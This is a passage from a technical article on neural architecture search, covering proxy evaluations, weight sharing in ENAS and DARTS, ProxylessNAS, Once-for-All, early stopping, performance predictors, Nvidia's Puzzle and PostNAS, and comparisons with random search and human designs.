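where $d$ is the difference between a design's rank after full training and its rank in the cheap test. If a cheap test swaps the top two of five designs and also the bottom two, the squared differences add up to 4, and $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

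In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues made the most systematic early study of which shortcuts preserve the ranking of networks. They trained 50 randomly generated image networks for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with those from 200 settings that used less compute. These settings combined narrower layers (fewer channels), smaller images, fewer epochs and only part of the training images.

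Training for more epochs improved the ranking, with most of the improvement between 30 and 60 epochs. For the same number of training steps, training on all the images for fewer epochs worked better than training on some of them for more. Smaller images usually made the ranking worse, but narrower layers, surprisingly, tended to improve it. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because narrow networks overfit less, meaning they memorise less of the training data.

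The proxy from the NASNet search used 20 epochs and had a rank correlation of 0.65. The one from AmoebaNet used 25 epochs and slightly narrower layers, and had a rank correlation of 0.70. Both also used networks with fewer cells, which made the ranking less accurate. The setting that Zhou and colleagues recommend scored 0.85. It uses 8 channels instead of the full network's 36, images of 8 × 8 pixels instead of 32 × 32, and 60 epochs. By their estimate, each epoch takes about 1/256 as much computation, so with a tenth of the epochs the whole test takes about 1/2,560 as much as full training.

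The 0.85 is probably a little high, because they picked the setting from 200 using the same 50 networks. Still, the new proxy also worked better in practice. In otherwise similar searches, NASNet's proxy led to a network with a test error of 3.20 percent after 21 GPU-days, and the new proxy led to one with an error of 2.60 percent after 8 GPU-days.

The best-of-$N$ formula shows how much a poor ranking reduces the lead. If true quality and the proxy's scores are both normal, selecting by a score with correlation $r$ gives about $r$ times the lead of perfect selection. With 100 candidates, a correlation of 0.85 gives a lead of 2.1 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.65 gives 1.6. Reaching 2.1 with the weaker proxy would take roughly 1,000 candidates. Final validation also takes more compute with a weaker proxy, since the best candidate may be far down the list. The NASNet team fully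 trained 250 finalists, while Zhou and colleagues trained five.

Seed noise reduces the lead in the same way. Noise as large as the real differences between designs has the same effect as a proxy with a correlation of 0.71. Repeated runs average out this noise, but they don't remove a proxy's consistent bias towards the wrong kind of design.

### Winners that fail at larger scale

Researchers usually save compute by testing language model designs on smaller models, but the best design can depend on size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced in language modelling. They measured the *compute-equivalent gain*, or how many times more compute the old design needs to match the new one. The gain was 7.9 at a loss that small models reach easily and 29 at a lower loss. From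 their fitted curves, they estimated a gain of about 77 at the amount of compute used for training in 2017. Most of the other changes they tested each gave a gain of less than 2, and a Transformer with the main later improvements scaled nearly the same way as one without them.

Gains grow in this way when loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to $C^{-b}$, where $C$ is compute. If the old design has exponent $b_1$ and the new one has a larger exponent $b_2$, setting their losses equal gives

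$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,1 - b_1/b_2}$$

with $C$ as the old design's compute. Take invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10. The gain then grows as $C^{0.2}$, or 2.5 times for every hundredfold increase. A new design that is only half as efficient as the old one at 10^16 FLOP would draw level at about 3 × 10^17 and be eight times as efficient at 10^22. A search that tested candidates at 10^16 FLOP would throw it away. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

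Their exact multipliers are uncertain because the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated beyond that. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But other comparisons show the same effect. In *Kunlun* (2026), two designs for recommendation systems each improved on a baseline by 0.31 percent at the smallest scale. With 30 times the computation, one improved by 0.79 percent and the other by 0.50 percent. Advantages can also shrink, as the Evolved Transformer's did.

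Some failures to transfer come from poor tuning of the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that 7.9 percent of random hyperparameter settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A search that gives every small candidate the same learning rate may therefore be ranking designs by how well that learning rate suits them. Lourie and colleagues needed about 256 settings per model size to get an accurate curve of loss against scale, and found no clear curve with 4 or 16. Even curves from well-tuned models became unreliable when extended far beyond the measured sizes.

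Testing one architecture carefully therefore takes a lot of compute. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes training each new design at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. One run at each budget adds up to 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP, or 133 hours on a GPU that sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The paper's most thorough option trains at least four model sizes at each budget and tries, for example, 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size. That takes at least 64 times as much compute, or over 8,500 GPU-hours per candidate. Designs that pass are then trained with a billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, which takes roughly another 900 GPU-hours. *ArchSpace* compares only finished runs, because rankings can reverse late in training as the learning rate falls.

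### Waiting for results

More processors shorten a search only if there is enough work that can start at once. Suppose a search trains $N$ candidates for $t$ hours each on $P$ processors, and needs $D$ rounds in which the new designs depend on earlier scores. Its wall-clock time is at least

$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{N t}{P},\; D t\right)$$

If a search tests 10,000 candidates in 50 rounds of 200, and each test takes one processor an hour, the search takes at least 100 hours on 100 processors and at least 50 hours on 200. Using more than 200 processors doesn't help, because each round has only 200 candidates. Random sampling tests all the candidates in one round, so 10,000 processors could finish it in an hour.

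In each AmoebaNet run, every GPU trained about 44 networks one after another. With 20,000 GPUs, the team could have trained all 20,000 candidates at once in 3.8 hours, but the program would have had no scores to learn from when it chose them, and evolution would have become random sampling. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation also need earlier scores to choose new candidates. The method that Wen and colleagues propose, however, needs only two rounds.

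Candidates also take different amounts of time to train. In NAS-Bench-101 the average is 32 minutes and the median 26, so some designs take much longer than most. A search that waits for the slowest design in each round leaves processors idle, while a search that doesn't wait must choose new designs before it has all the results. Spreading each training run over many processors reduces $t$. Zhou and colleagues note that other teams have cut training times to minutes this way, but they used thousands of GPUs and didn't greatly reduce the total computation.

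### Candidates that fail to run

A program that assembles networks from a fixed list of parts can ensure that every candidate starts training, but a language model that writes new code can produce candidates that crash or run out of memory. Others start normally and then diverge, meaning their loss shoots up and never recovers.

If a share $f$ of candidates fail after using a share $u$ of a normal run, each usable score takes the compute of $1 + uf/(1-f)$ normal runs on average. That is 1.125 runs if a fifth of candidates fail halfway through, and 1.5 if half do. A crash in the first seconds wastes almost no training compute, but it still wastes the work of generating the proposal and may lose the search a round.

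A training run can also fail by chance. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, one method diverged in one of its three runs at 1.3 billion parameters and trained normally in the other two. A search that ran the method only once might have discarded it.

### Which of these costs can judgement reduce?

Human researchers face most of the same problems. Confirming a difference of half a standard deviation between two recipes takes 50 runs of each, whether a person or a program proposed them. People also have to wait for results, and they can draw the wrong conclusions about large models from small experiments.

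Judgement helps most by reducing the number of candidates to test. If a researcher's ideas are on average one standard deviation better than random designs, and just as varied, the best of 10 can be expected to beat the average random design by 1 + 1.54 = 2.54 standard deviations, slightly more than the best of 100 random designs would. If the ideas are two standard deviations better, 10 of them match about 3,000 random designs. The advantage shrinks if the ideas resemble each other. If the ideas in the first case varied half as much, the best of 10 would lead by only 1.77 standard deviations, the same as the best of 16 random designs.

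Experience can also help researchers spot designs that would crash and judge which shortcuts to trust. It helps less when a design's value depends on scale. The original Transformer normalised its signals after each sublayer (post-norm), and in 2018 researchers tried normalising them beforehand (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis helped settle the question only in 2020, after nearly three years.

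Lourie and colleagues later reached the same answer with 1,535 small training runs, which together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. They knew the answer in advance, and their curves alone did not settle the question, because one way of fitting them predicted that post-norm would eventually do better at sizes larger than those tested. They chose pre-norm because it did better near the sizes they had measured and because post-norm was harder to tune throughout.

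## How was the search made cheaper, and what was lost?

From 2018 onwards, researchers cut the computation needed for architecture search on small images from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Most of the saving came from evaluating candidates with less computation. Some methods share weights between candidates, some stop training poor candidates early, and some predict a candidate's score instead of measuring it. All of these make the scores less reliable, and with weight sharing the ranking of candidates was sometimes close to random.

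### Sharing weights: ENAS

Zoph and Le's search trained each child network, recorded its accuracy and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) kept the weights. Its method, ENAS, builds one large network, now usually called a *supernet*, that contains every architecture in the search space. Each possible operation at each position has its own weights. A candidate architecture is a selection of these operations, and it reuses any weights they gained when earlier candidates were trained.

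ENAS alternates between two kinds of training:

1. It holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights on one pass through the training images. For each batch, the controller picks a candidate, and only that candidate's weights change.
2. It holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller with REINFORCE, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images, which takes no training to measure.

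At the end of the search, the controller generates several candidate architectures. The program scores each on a single batch of data and trains only the best one from scratch.

The ENAS search took 0.45 days on one gaming card, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, while NASNet's had taken 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days by Pham and colleagues' count. The resulting network had a test error of 2.89 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65 percent for NASNet. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to ENAS skipping the last step of the NASNet search, which trained many finalists and kept the best. ENAS also had an easier problem, with 5 operations to choose from instead of 13. Its search space has about 3 × 10^25 descriptions, compared with 5 × 10^36 for NASNet's when counted the same way.

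### DARTS: search by gradient descent

ENAS still needed a controller and trial and error, because a choice between two operations has no gradient. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller by turning each choice into a blend. Where a cell could have a convolution, a pooling layer or some other operation, DARTS runs all of them and adds up their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x)$$

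Here $x$ is the input, $O$ is the set of candidate operations, and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable number for operation $o$. The fraction, called a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With three operations and $\alpha$ values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Since the shares vary smoothly, the program can compute how a small change in any $\alpha$ would affect the loss.

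The search repeats two steps:

1. Adjust the $\alpha$ values to lower the loss on the validation data.
2. Adjust the ordinary weights $w$ to lower the loss on the training data.

Strictly, the first step should use the weights that full training would produce for the current $\alpha$. DARTS replaces that full training with a single step of size $\xi$:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi\,\nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

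The *second-order* version accounts for the effect of changing $\alpha$ on this training step. The *first-order* version sets $\xi$ to zero and treats the current weights as final, which is faster but gave worse networks. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the procedure converges.

At the end of the search, DARTS turns the blend into an ordinary network. For each node in an image cell, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares, each from a different earlier node, and deletes the rest. It then discards all the weights, stacks copies of the cell into a larger network and trains that network from scratch.

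One search took a day on a GTX 1080 Ti. Because results varied between runs, Liu and colleagues ran the search four times and reported a search time of 4 GPU-days (1.5 for the first-order version). That figure excludes 1 GPU-day to choose among the four cells and 1.5 to train the final network, so the whole procedure took 6.5 GPU-days. The final network had a test error of 2.76 percent, compared with 2.55 percent for the best AmoebaNet of similar size, whose search took 3,150 GPU-days.

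Running every operation at once uses a lot of memory, so DARTS searched with a network of 8 narrow cells and built the final network from 20 wider ones. This means it still depended on a proxy evaluation.

### Shared weights rank candidates poorly

These methods assume that a candidate that scores well with shared weights will also do well when trained alone. Researchers usually test this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, by comparing the ranking of candidates under shared weights with their ranking when trained alone. Tau is the share of candidate pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75 percent of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

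Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, trained all 32 recurrent cells in a small search space ten times each, which took around 5,000 GPU-hours. The resulting ranking was essentially uncorrelated with the one from shared weights (Kendall's tau of −0.004). For image networks, tau was 0.195, which means that shared weights put about 60 percent of pairs in the right order.

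Other results are less bleak. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found an average tau of 0.46 to 0.51 in a space of 64 image cells. But the candidate that the supernet ranked first had an average true rank between 15th and 19th. A random pick would average 32nd or 33rd, and the candidate that came first in a single round of ordinary training averaged about 5th.

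The candidates also interfere with one another. In the same experiments, training one candidate on a single batch at the very end could make it the top scorer. In one run, tau swung between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs, so the result depended heavily on when training stopped. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes a similar test with 10,000 candidates. After 150 epochs of training, 12 more steps reversed the order of nearly a quarter of pairs (tau between the old and new rankings was 0.547).

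Noise of this kind would average out over repeated runs, but Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2020), in *How does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?*, also found a consistent bias. Across five search spaces, supernets trained for different lengths of time produced similar rankings, even where those rankings were all wrong. They ranked designs higher for being large or using certain operations. This bias helped on NAS-Bench-101, where designs with the favoured operation, a 3×3 convolution, are relatively good. Even there, ranking networks by their number of parameters gave a better correlation with the true ranking (0.67) than any of the supernets did. On NAS-Bench-201 the supernets' correlation reached 0.7, but they ranked designs higher for using the same convolution in a position where almost all the best designs pass the input on unchanged. In the recurrent space the correlation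 was sometimes negative. Zhang, Zhang and Yang conclude that weight sharing can find the top 10 percent of designs but struggles to find the best.

Results from a narrow search space can look much better. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) reports correlations close to 1 on one accuracy measure in a search for networks that estimate what students know. That test used 50 randomly generated architectures, which probably differed more in quality than the leading candidates in a search do.

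One way to improve the ranking is to share weights among fewer architectures. *Few-shot Neural Architecture Search* (2020) splits the supernet into several smaller ones, each covering part of the search space. More splits improve the ranking but lengthen training, which the method generally caps at twice the time for a single supernet. *Generalizing Few-Shot NAS with Gradient Matching* (2022) found that this method still ranked the best designs poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.117 among the top 1 percent in NAS-Bench-201. The newer method raised the correlation to 0.532 by grouping operations that change the shared weights in similar directions during training. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and Yang, random splitting hardly helped until each supernet covered only 244 architectures, so where to split seems to matter more than how many parts to make.

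A repair that takes less compute is to train each candidate briefly on its own, starting from the shared weights. In the 64-cell space, five batches per candidate raised tau to nearly 0.8, about as good as one round of training from scratch. A large space has too many designs to do this for all of them, but it could improve a shortlist.

### DARTS can collapse

Another problem with DARTS is that it often selects cells made mostly of *skip connections*, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to learn. Human designers use some skip connections because they make deep networks easier to train, but a cell made mostly of them can't learn much. According to *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022), a search of around 200 epochs can end with a skip connection in every position.

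Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* that DARTS can fail badly even on simplified versions of its search space, which should have been easier to search. In one version, each position could hold either a 3×3 convolution or an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise in five of the eight positions in the normal cell.

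In a space of 81 architectures, all of which the team had already trained, DARTS came close to the best one but moved away from it after about 40 epochs. The supernet's validation error stayed low, so it didn't show that the search was getting worse.

Two explanations fit these results. Zela and colleagues attribute them to the last step, where DARTS turns the blend into a discrete network. If the loss curves sharply around the final $\alpha$ values, rounding them to a single choice can raise the loss a lot. Across 24 architectures in one search space, the maximum curvature had a correlation of 0.87 with test error.

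The other explanation is that skip connections help the supernet to learn. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey, describes a theorem that a supernet trains faster the more skip connections it contains. Gradient descent therefore increases their share, whether or not they would be useful in the final network. This would also explain why changing the learning rate or adding dropout only delays the collapse, as *DARTS+* (2019) reports.

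Zela and colleagues stopped the search when the curvature had risen by more than a third in five epochs, and went back to the architecture from before the rise. In the space with the noise operation, this cut the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.95 to 4.17 percent. They also ran the search four times with different amounts of regularisation, which discourages overfitting, and kept the best result. Its error was 3.56 percent, compared with 7.20 percent for the best of four ordinary runs.

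On the original DARTS search space, however, the second repair did not lower the error on CIFAR-10 (2.95 percent, against 2.91 for ordinary DARTS). It did lower the error on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, from 20.6 to 18.0 percent. Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS on CIFAR-10, so its settings may have suited that dataset unusually well.

In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that stopping the search at a curvature threshold can reject good architectures if the threshold is wrong. They instead add a skip connection that isn't one of the candidates. This makes the supernet easier to train, so the search no longer favors the candidate skip connection for that reason.

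### ProxylessNAS and the 200 GPU-hours

Cai, Zhu and Han (2018) designed *ProxylessNAS* to search directly on ImageNet instead of on small images. DARTS would have needed too much memory, because it uses roughly $N$ times as much as an ordinary network when each position has $N$ candidate operations. ProxylessNAS keeps the softmax shares but treats them as probabilities. For each batch, it draws one operation per position and runs only that one. To update the shares, it draws two operations, compares them, and makes one more probable and the other less so.

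Speed on a particular device was part of the objective. The team measured 5,000 architectures on a phone and used most of them to build a model that predicts running time. The search then added the expected time to the loss:

$$E[\text{time}] = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}\, F(o_{ij})$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of operation $j$ in position $i$ and $F$ is its predicted time. Without this term, the search produced a network that took 158 milliseconds per image. After shrinking it to 83 milliseconds, the team measured an accuracy of 71.8 percent. With the term, they got 74.2 percent at 79 milliseconds. The best version, which used REINFORCE for the updates, reached 74.6 percent at 78 milliseconds. The human-designed MobileNetV2 scored 72.0 percent at 75.

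The search took 200 GPU-hours. MIT News' *Kicking neural network design automation into high gear* compared this with 48,000 for a Google search, which is the figure for NASNet. The ratio of 240 is real as far as it goes, but it leaves out several things:

- **Final training.** A later paper from the same group, by Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), *Once-for-All*, adds 300 GPU-hours to train the network that the search found. The total is then 500.
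- **Hardware and task.** NASNet's hours were on older P100 chips, and its search ignored speed. ProxylessNAS ran on newer V100s and aimed at the phone used in the test.
- **Human design.** The search space consists of variations on MobileNetV2. Each block chooses a filter size, a width and, in most places, whether to exist at all. Zhang, Zhang and Yang count about 2 × 10^17 networks in one version of it, compared with NASNet's 5 × 10^36 descriptions.
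- **Development.** The 200 hours cover one successful search, without the experiments that made the method work.

The other common comparison is with the 40,000 GPU-hours attributed to MnasNet, a Google search. Cai, Zhu and Han estimated that figure by calculating how long it would take to train the search's 8,000 candidates for five epochs each on their own GPUs.

People designed the search space, but their choices did not fully determine the result. For GPUs, the search selected some 7×7 filters, which engineers had mostly stopped using because several small filters need less computation than one large one. GPUs do many calculations at once, so they can process a large filter efficiently.

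ProxylessNAS has to search and train again for every device. *Once-for-All* avoids this by making the supernet good enough to use directly. It trains the largest network first, then gradually adds networks with smaller filters and fewer, narrower layers, so that small networks start from well-trained weights. The finished supernet contains about 2 × 10^19 networks, and engineers can extract one for a given device without retraining it. Because the extracted network keeps the shared weights, its final score is the same as its score during the search.

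| Method | GPU-hours for one device | GPU-hours for 40 devices |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (human design, training only) | 150 | 6,000 |
| DARTS | 346 | 13,840 |
| ProxylessNAS | 500 | 20,000 |
| Once-for-All | 1,240 | 1,240 |

*Once-for-All* takes more compute than ProxylessNAS for one or two devices and less for three or more. It breaks even with MobileNetV2 at nine devices, but this table counts the human design effort as zero because nobody recorded the engineers' time.

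### Stopping poor candidates early

Another way to save compute is to train each candidate separately but stop training most of them early. *Successive halving* trains many candidates for a short time, keeps the best fraction (often a third rather than half), trains those for longer, and repeats.

Suppose that full training takes 81 epochs, an epoch takes two minutes on one GPU, and the search starts with 81 candidates:

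| Round | Candidates | Trained up to | Extra epochs in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 epoch | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 epochs | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 epochs | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 epochs | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 epochs | 54 |

Successive halving takes 297 epochs in total, or 9.9 GPU-hours. Training all 81 candidates fully would take 6,561 epochs, or 219 GPU-hours, 22 times as much. Fewer than four candidates could be fully trained in 297 epochs. By the best-of-$N$ formula, the best of 81 designs leads the average by 2.43 standard deviations, and the best of four by only 1.03. Successive halving would therefore do better than fully training four candidates even if its early cuts lost half of the 2.43 lead.

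Successive halving can eliminate a design in the first round because it learns slowly, even if it would perform well after full training. Hyperband, a 2017 method, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times. Some runs start with many candidates and short training, and others start with fewer candidates and longer training. However, the runs with longer training use compute that a single aggressive run would have saved.

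### Predicting scores from a sample

A *performance predictor* is a small model that predicts a network's accuracy from its description. The search trains a sample of architectures, fits the predictor to their scores, uses it to rate thousands of others, and trains only the highest-rated ones.

The predictor itself takes almost no compute. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) reports over 15 GPU-hours for training 100 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and 20 seconds of extra work for its predictor. On larger tasks, training the sample of architectures can take a great deal of compute. In *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures via Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain* (2021), each ImageNet candidate took about 80 GPU-hours to train. Training all 234 candidates would have taken 780 GPU-days, and skipping 140 of them reduced the total to 313.

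With weight sharing, collecting the sample takes far less compute. *Once-for-All* measured the accuracy of 16,000 networks from its supernet in 40 GPU-hours, or nine GPU-seconds each, because none of them needed training. Its accuracy predictor had a typical error of 0.21 percentage points on networks not used to train it.

If a predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the design it rates highest out of 10,000 should be about 0.8 × 3.86 = 3.1 standard deviations better than average. Finding a design that good by fully training randomly chosen designs would take around 600 training runs, so a predictor that needs only 100 would save most of the compute. But this assumes the correlation holds among the best designs. An error of 0.21 points is small compared with the range of quality across a whole search space, but it can exceed the differences between the leading candidates.

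### Generating architectures

A predictor can only rate the designs it is given. A *generative model* learns a distribution over architectures and samples new ones from it, so the search doesn't have to list or mutate designs one by one.

*Learning Where to Look* (Jovita Lukasik, Steffen Jung and Margret Keuper, 2022) pairs a predictor with a generator that turns random numbers into a graph of operations. In each round, the generator produces a batch of designs, the predictor picks the most promising, and the search looks up their true accuracy. Both models then train on the results, with more weight on the better designs, so the generator gradually shifts towards good regions of the search space.

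Researchers measure the compute such methods need in *queries*, each of which stands for training one network. This method used about 200 queries on NAS-Bench-101. Training that many networks at 32 minutes each would take a little over 100 hours on one TPU. But the best of 200 random designs would be in about the top 0.5 percent, so finding a good design in few queries doesn't by itself show that the generator is responsible for the result.

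DiffusionNAG, from 2023, generates architectures with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from a random graph and removes noise in small steps, while a predictor steers each step towards designs that should do well on a given dataset. Only a handful of the resulting designs then need to be trained on that dataset. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 35 times over earlier methods that also transfer knowledge between datasets. This figure excludes the work of preparing the predictor, which learned from thousands of architectures that had each already been trained and tested on other data.

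### Starting from a trained language model

Even one full training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so some recent searches start from a trained model and replace parts of it.

Nvidia's Puzzle, from 2024, takes this approach with Meta's Llama 70B, which has 80 layers. For each layer it considers 6 versions of the attention part, which moves information between words, and 9 of the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Some versions are smaller, and one option is to delete the part. That gives 54 options per layer and 54^80, or about 10^138, possible models. Puzzle avoids training whole candidates:

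1. It trains each replacement part separately to copy the output of the original part. There are at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 parts to train.
2. It puts each replacement into the original model by itself and measures the damage.
3. An optimisation program picks the combination with the least total damage that fits the limits on memory and speed.
4. The assembled model trains further, with the original as its teacher.

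The resulting models, with about 50 billion parameters, ran 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4 percent of its benchmark accuracy. The third step assumes that the total damage from replacing layers is the sum of the damage from each replacement. Two replacements that are harmless separately could do harm together, and the final training has to repair any such harm.

PostNAS, the method behind Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron models of 2025, changes only the attention layers. Its designers include Han Cai and Song Han, who developed ProxylessNAS. Full attention uses every earlier word, which becomes slow in long texts. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory instead, but it tends to lose details. PostNAS freezes the feed-forward weights of a trained model and builds a supernet in which each layer can use either kind of attention. It searches the supernet for the few layers where full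 attention matters most, then compares linear designs for the others and tunes their sizes for the hardware. The 2-billion-parameter model kept full attention in only two layers. It matched or beat similar-sized models on many benchmarks and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast when the input was very long.

The new training is a small part of the compute behind these models:

| | Inherited training | New training after the search |
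|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 15 trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP | up to 45 billion tokens, about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 18 trillion tokens, about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 400 billion tokens, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP |

These FLOP figures are estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens and exclude the search itself. For Jet-Nemotron, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the inherited training took about 34 times as much compute as the new training. For Puzzle, it took over 400 times as much.

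Leaving out the inherited compute is reasonable for a company that wants a faster version of an existing model, because that model has already been trained. The omission matters more for a company choosing an architecture for its next model. Both methods favour parts that fit well into a network trained with ordinary attention, so a design that copies the old layers badly would lose even if it would learn better when trained from scratch.

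## Did search algorithms beat random sampling and human designers?

By 2019 a search took only a few GPU-days, so researchers could rerun published methods and check how much the search algorithm contributed. It contributed little on the standard small benchmarks and more in larger search spaces. How the resulting networks compare with human designs depends heavily on how each network was trained.

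### Two random baselines

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines. *Random sampling* draws one architecture and trains it, so its expected score is the average of the search space, while *random search* draws many, tests them and keeps the best. A method that only matches random sampling has learned nothing useful about the space. One that beats random sampling but not random search has found good designs, but no better than those a much simpler procedure would find.

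Early papers tested few random architectures. The ENAS paper compared its method with only one, and the DARTS paper used 8 for language and 24 for images. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. It used a form of successive halving that keeps the best quarter of the candidates in each round, and tested over 300 recurrent cells for Penn Treebank and over 700 image cells for CIFAR-10.

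They also tried random search with weight sharing, which works much like ENAS but picks its candidates at random instead of with a controller.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, as the DARTS team ran it | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29 | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03 | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85 | 9.7 |
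| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78 | 10 |

Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on language by less than the variation between its own runs, since a second run had a worse perplexity of 56.5. On images, random search averaged 2.92 percent error over six runs, slightly worse than DARTS.

Human designs did well in the same comparison. An LSTM with an improved output layer reached a perplexity of 54.4, better than any cell found by search. Li and Talwalkar expect that the same output layer would improve their cell too. On CIFAR-10, the best human network had an error of 2.31 percent, but it used 26 million parameters, against 4.3 million for the network from random search with weight sharing.

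Yu and colleagues compared random sampling with ENAS, DARTS and NAO (a search guided by a performance predictor), running each search ten times and training every chosen network from scratch. On Penn Treebank, random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged about 96.5 percent accuracy and the best method, NAO, averaged 96.9. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly beat random sampling, but in their own statistical tests ENAS and NAO had a significant, though very small, lead on images.

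Their next experiment helps explain why. They replaced the scores from shared weights with true accuracies from NAS-Bench-101, where every design has already been trained. ENAS's chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7 to 90 percent, and NAO's rose from 62 to 92 percent. Both algorithms searched well with accurate scores, but getting those scores normally requires the separate training runs that weight sharing was meant to avoid.

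### The training recipe mattered more

A published accuracy reflects the search algorithm, the search space and the training recipe together. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated them for eight methods on five image datasets. For each method they trained eight searched architectures and eight random ones, all from that method's own search space and with its own recipe. They then computed

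$$\text{relative improvement} = 100 \times \frac{\text{searched accuracy} - \text{random accuracy}}{\text{random accuracy}}$$

A good training recipe or a well-built search space raises the accuracy of both searched and random architectures, so any remaining difference between them is mostly due to the search algorithm. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

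They then trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with different training recipes. Switching from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 3 percentage points, while the best gain from search on that dataset was 0.69 points. Some of the 3 points came from a bigger network, because the elaborate recipe included wider layers. With that recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point below the record.

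Networks in the DARTS search space also differed little in accuracy, so a search algorithm had little to gain. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 networks sampled at random from the space. The networks averaged 97.03 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst reached 96.18 percent. The DARTS team's published network, at 97.24 percent, is less than one standard deviation above that average. Retraining a network with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, so noise accounted for much of the ranking within the space.

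### Who deserves the credit?

If almost every architecture in a search space scores about as well as the winner, the winner must be good mainly because of features they all share. Human designers chose those features. In the DARTS space, they chose to build the network as a stack of cells, and they set the number of cells, the points where the image shrinks and the list of operations.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the list of operations mattered by replacing it with a deliberately poor one, with plain convolutions as large as 11×11. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so the layout people had fixed mattered more than the operations the search chose between.

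One human idea can raise the chance of finding a good network as much as drawing many more random samples. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) compares a space of plain networks with a space of ResNets, which add skip connections, a technique people invented in 2015. Over 80 percent of the ResNets had an error below 8 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the plain networks. Ten draws from the plain space have about the same chance of producing at least one network below 8 percent error ($1 - 0.85^{10} = 0.80$) as one draw from the ResNet space.

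*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) goes much further, stating that architecture search "by and large does not work". Its main example is a 2019 study in which image networks wired by standard random-graph generators reached competitive accuracy. According to the critique, most later papers that cited the study treated it as evidence that search is effective.

That conclusion is too strong. A narrow range of scores shows that there is little left to find in a search space, but not how the same algorithm would do in a more varied one. The argument also relies on a clearer division between human and machine work than there is. In the ProxylessNAS space, for example, people set the number of filters in each layer by hand, but they copied the numbers from a network that an earlier search had found. When Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture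 search?*, replaced those numbers with the simple doubling rules that human designers often use and searched again, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

### Search does better in larger spaces

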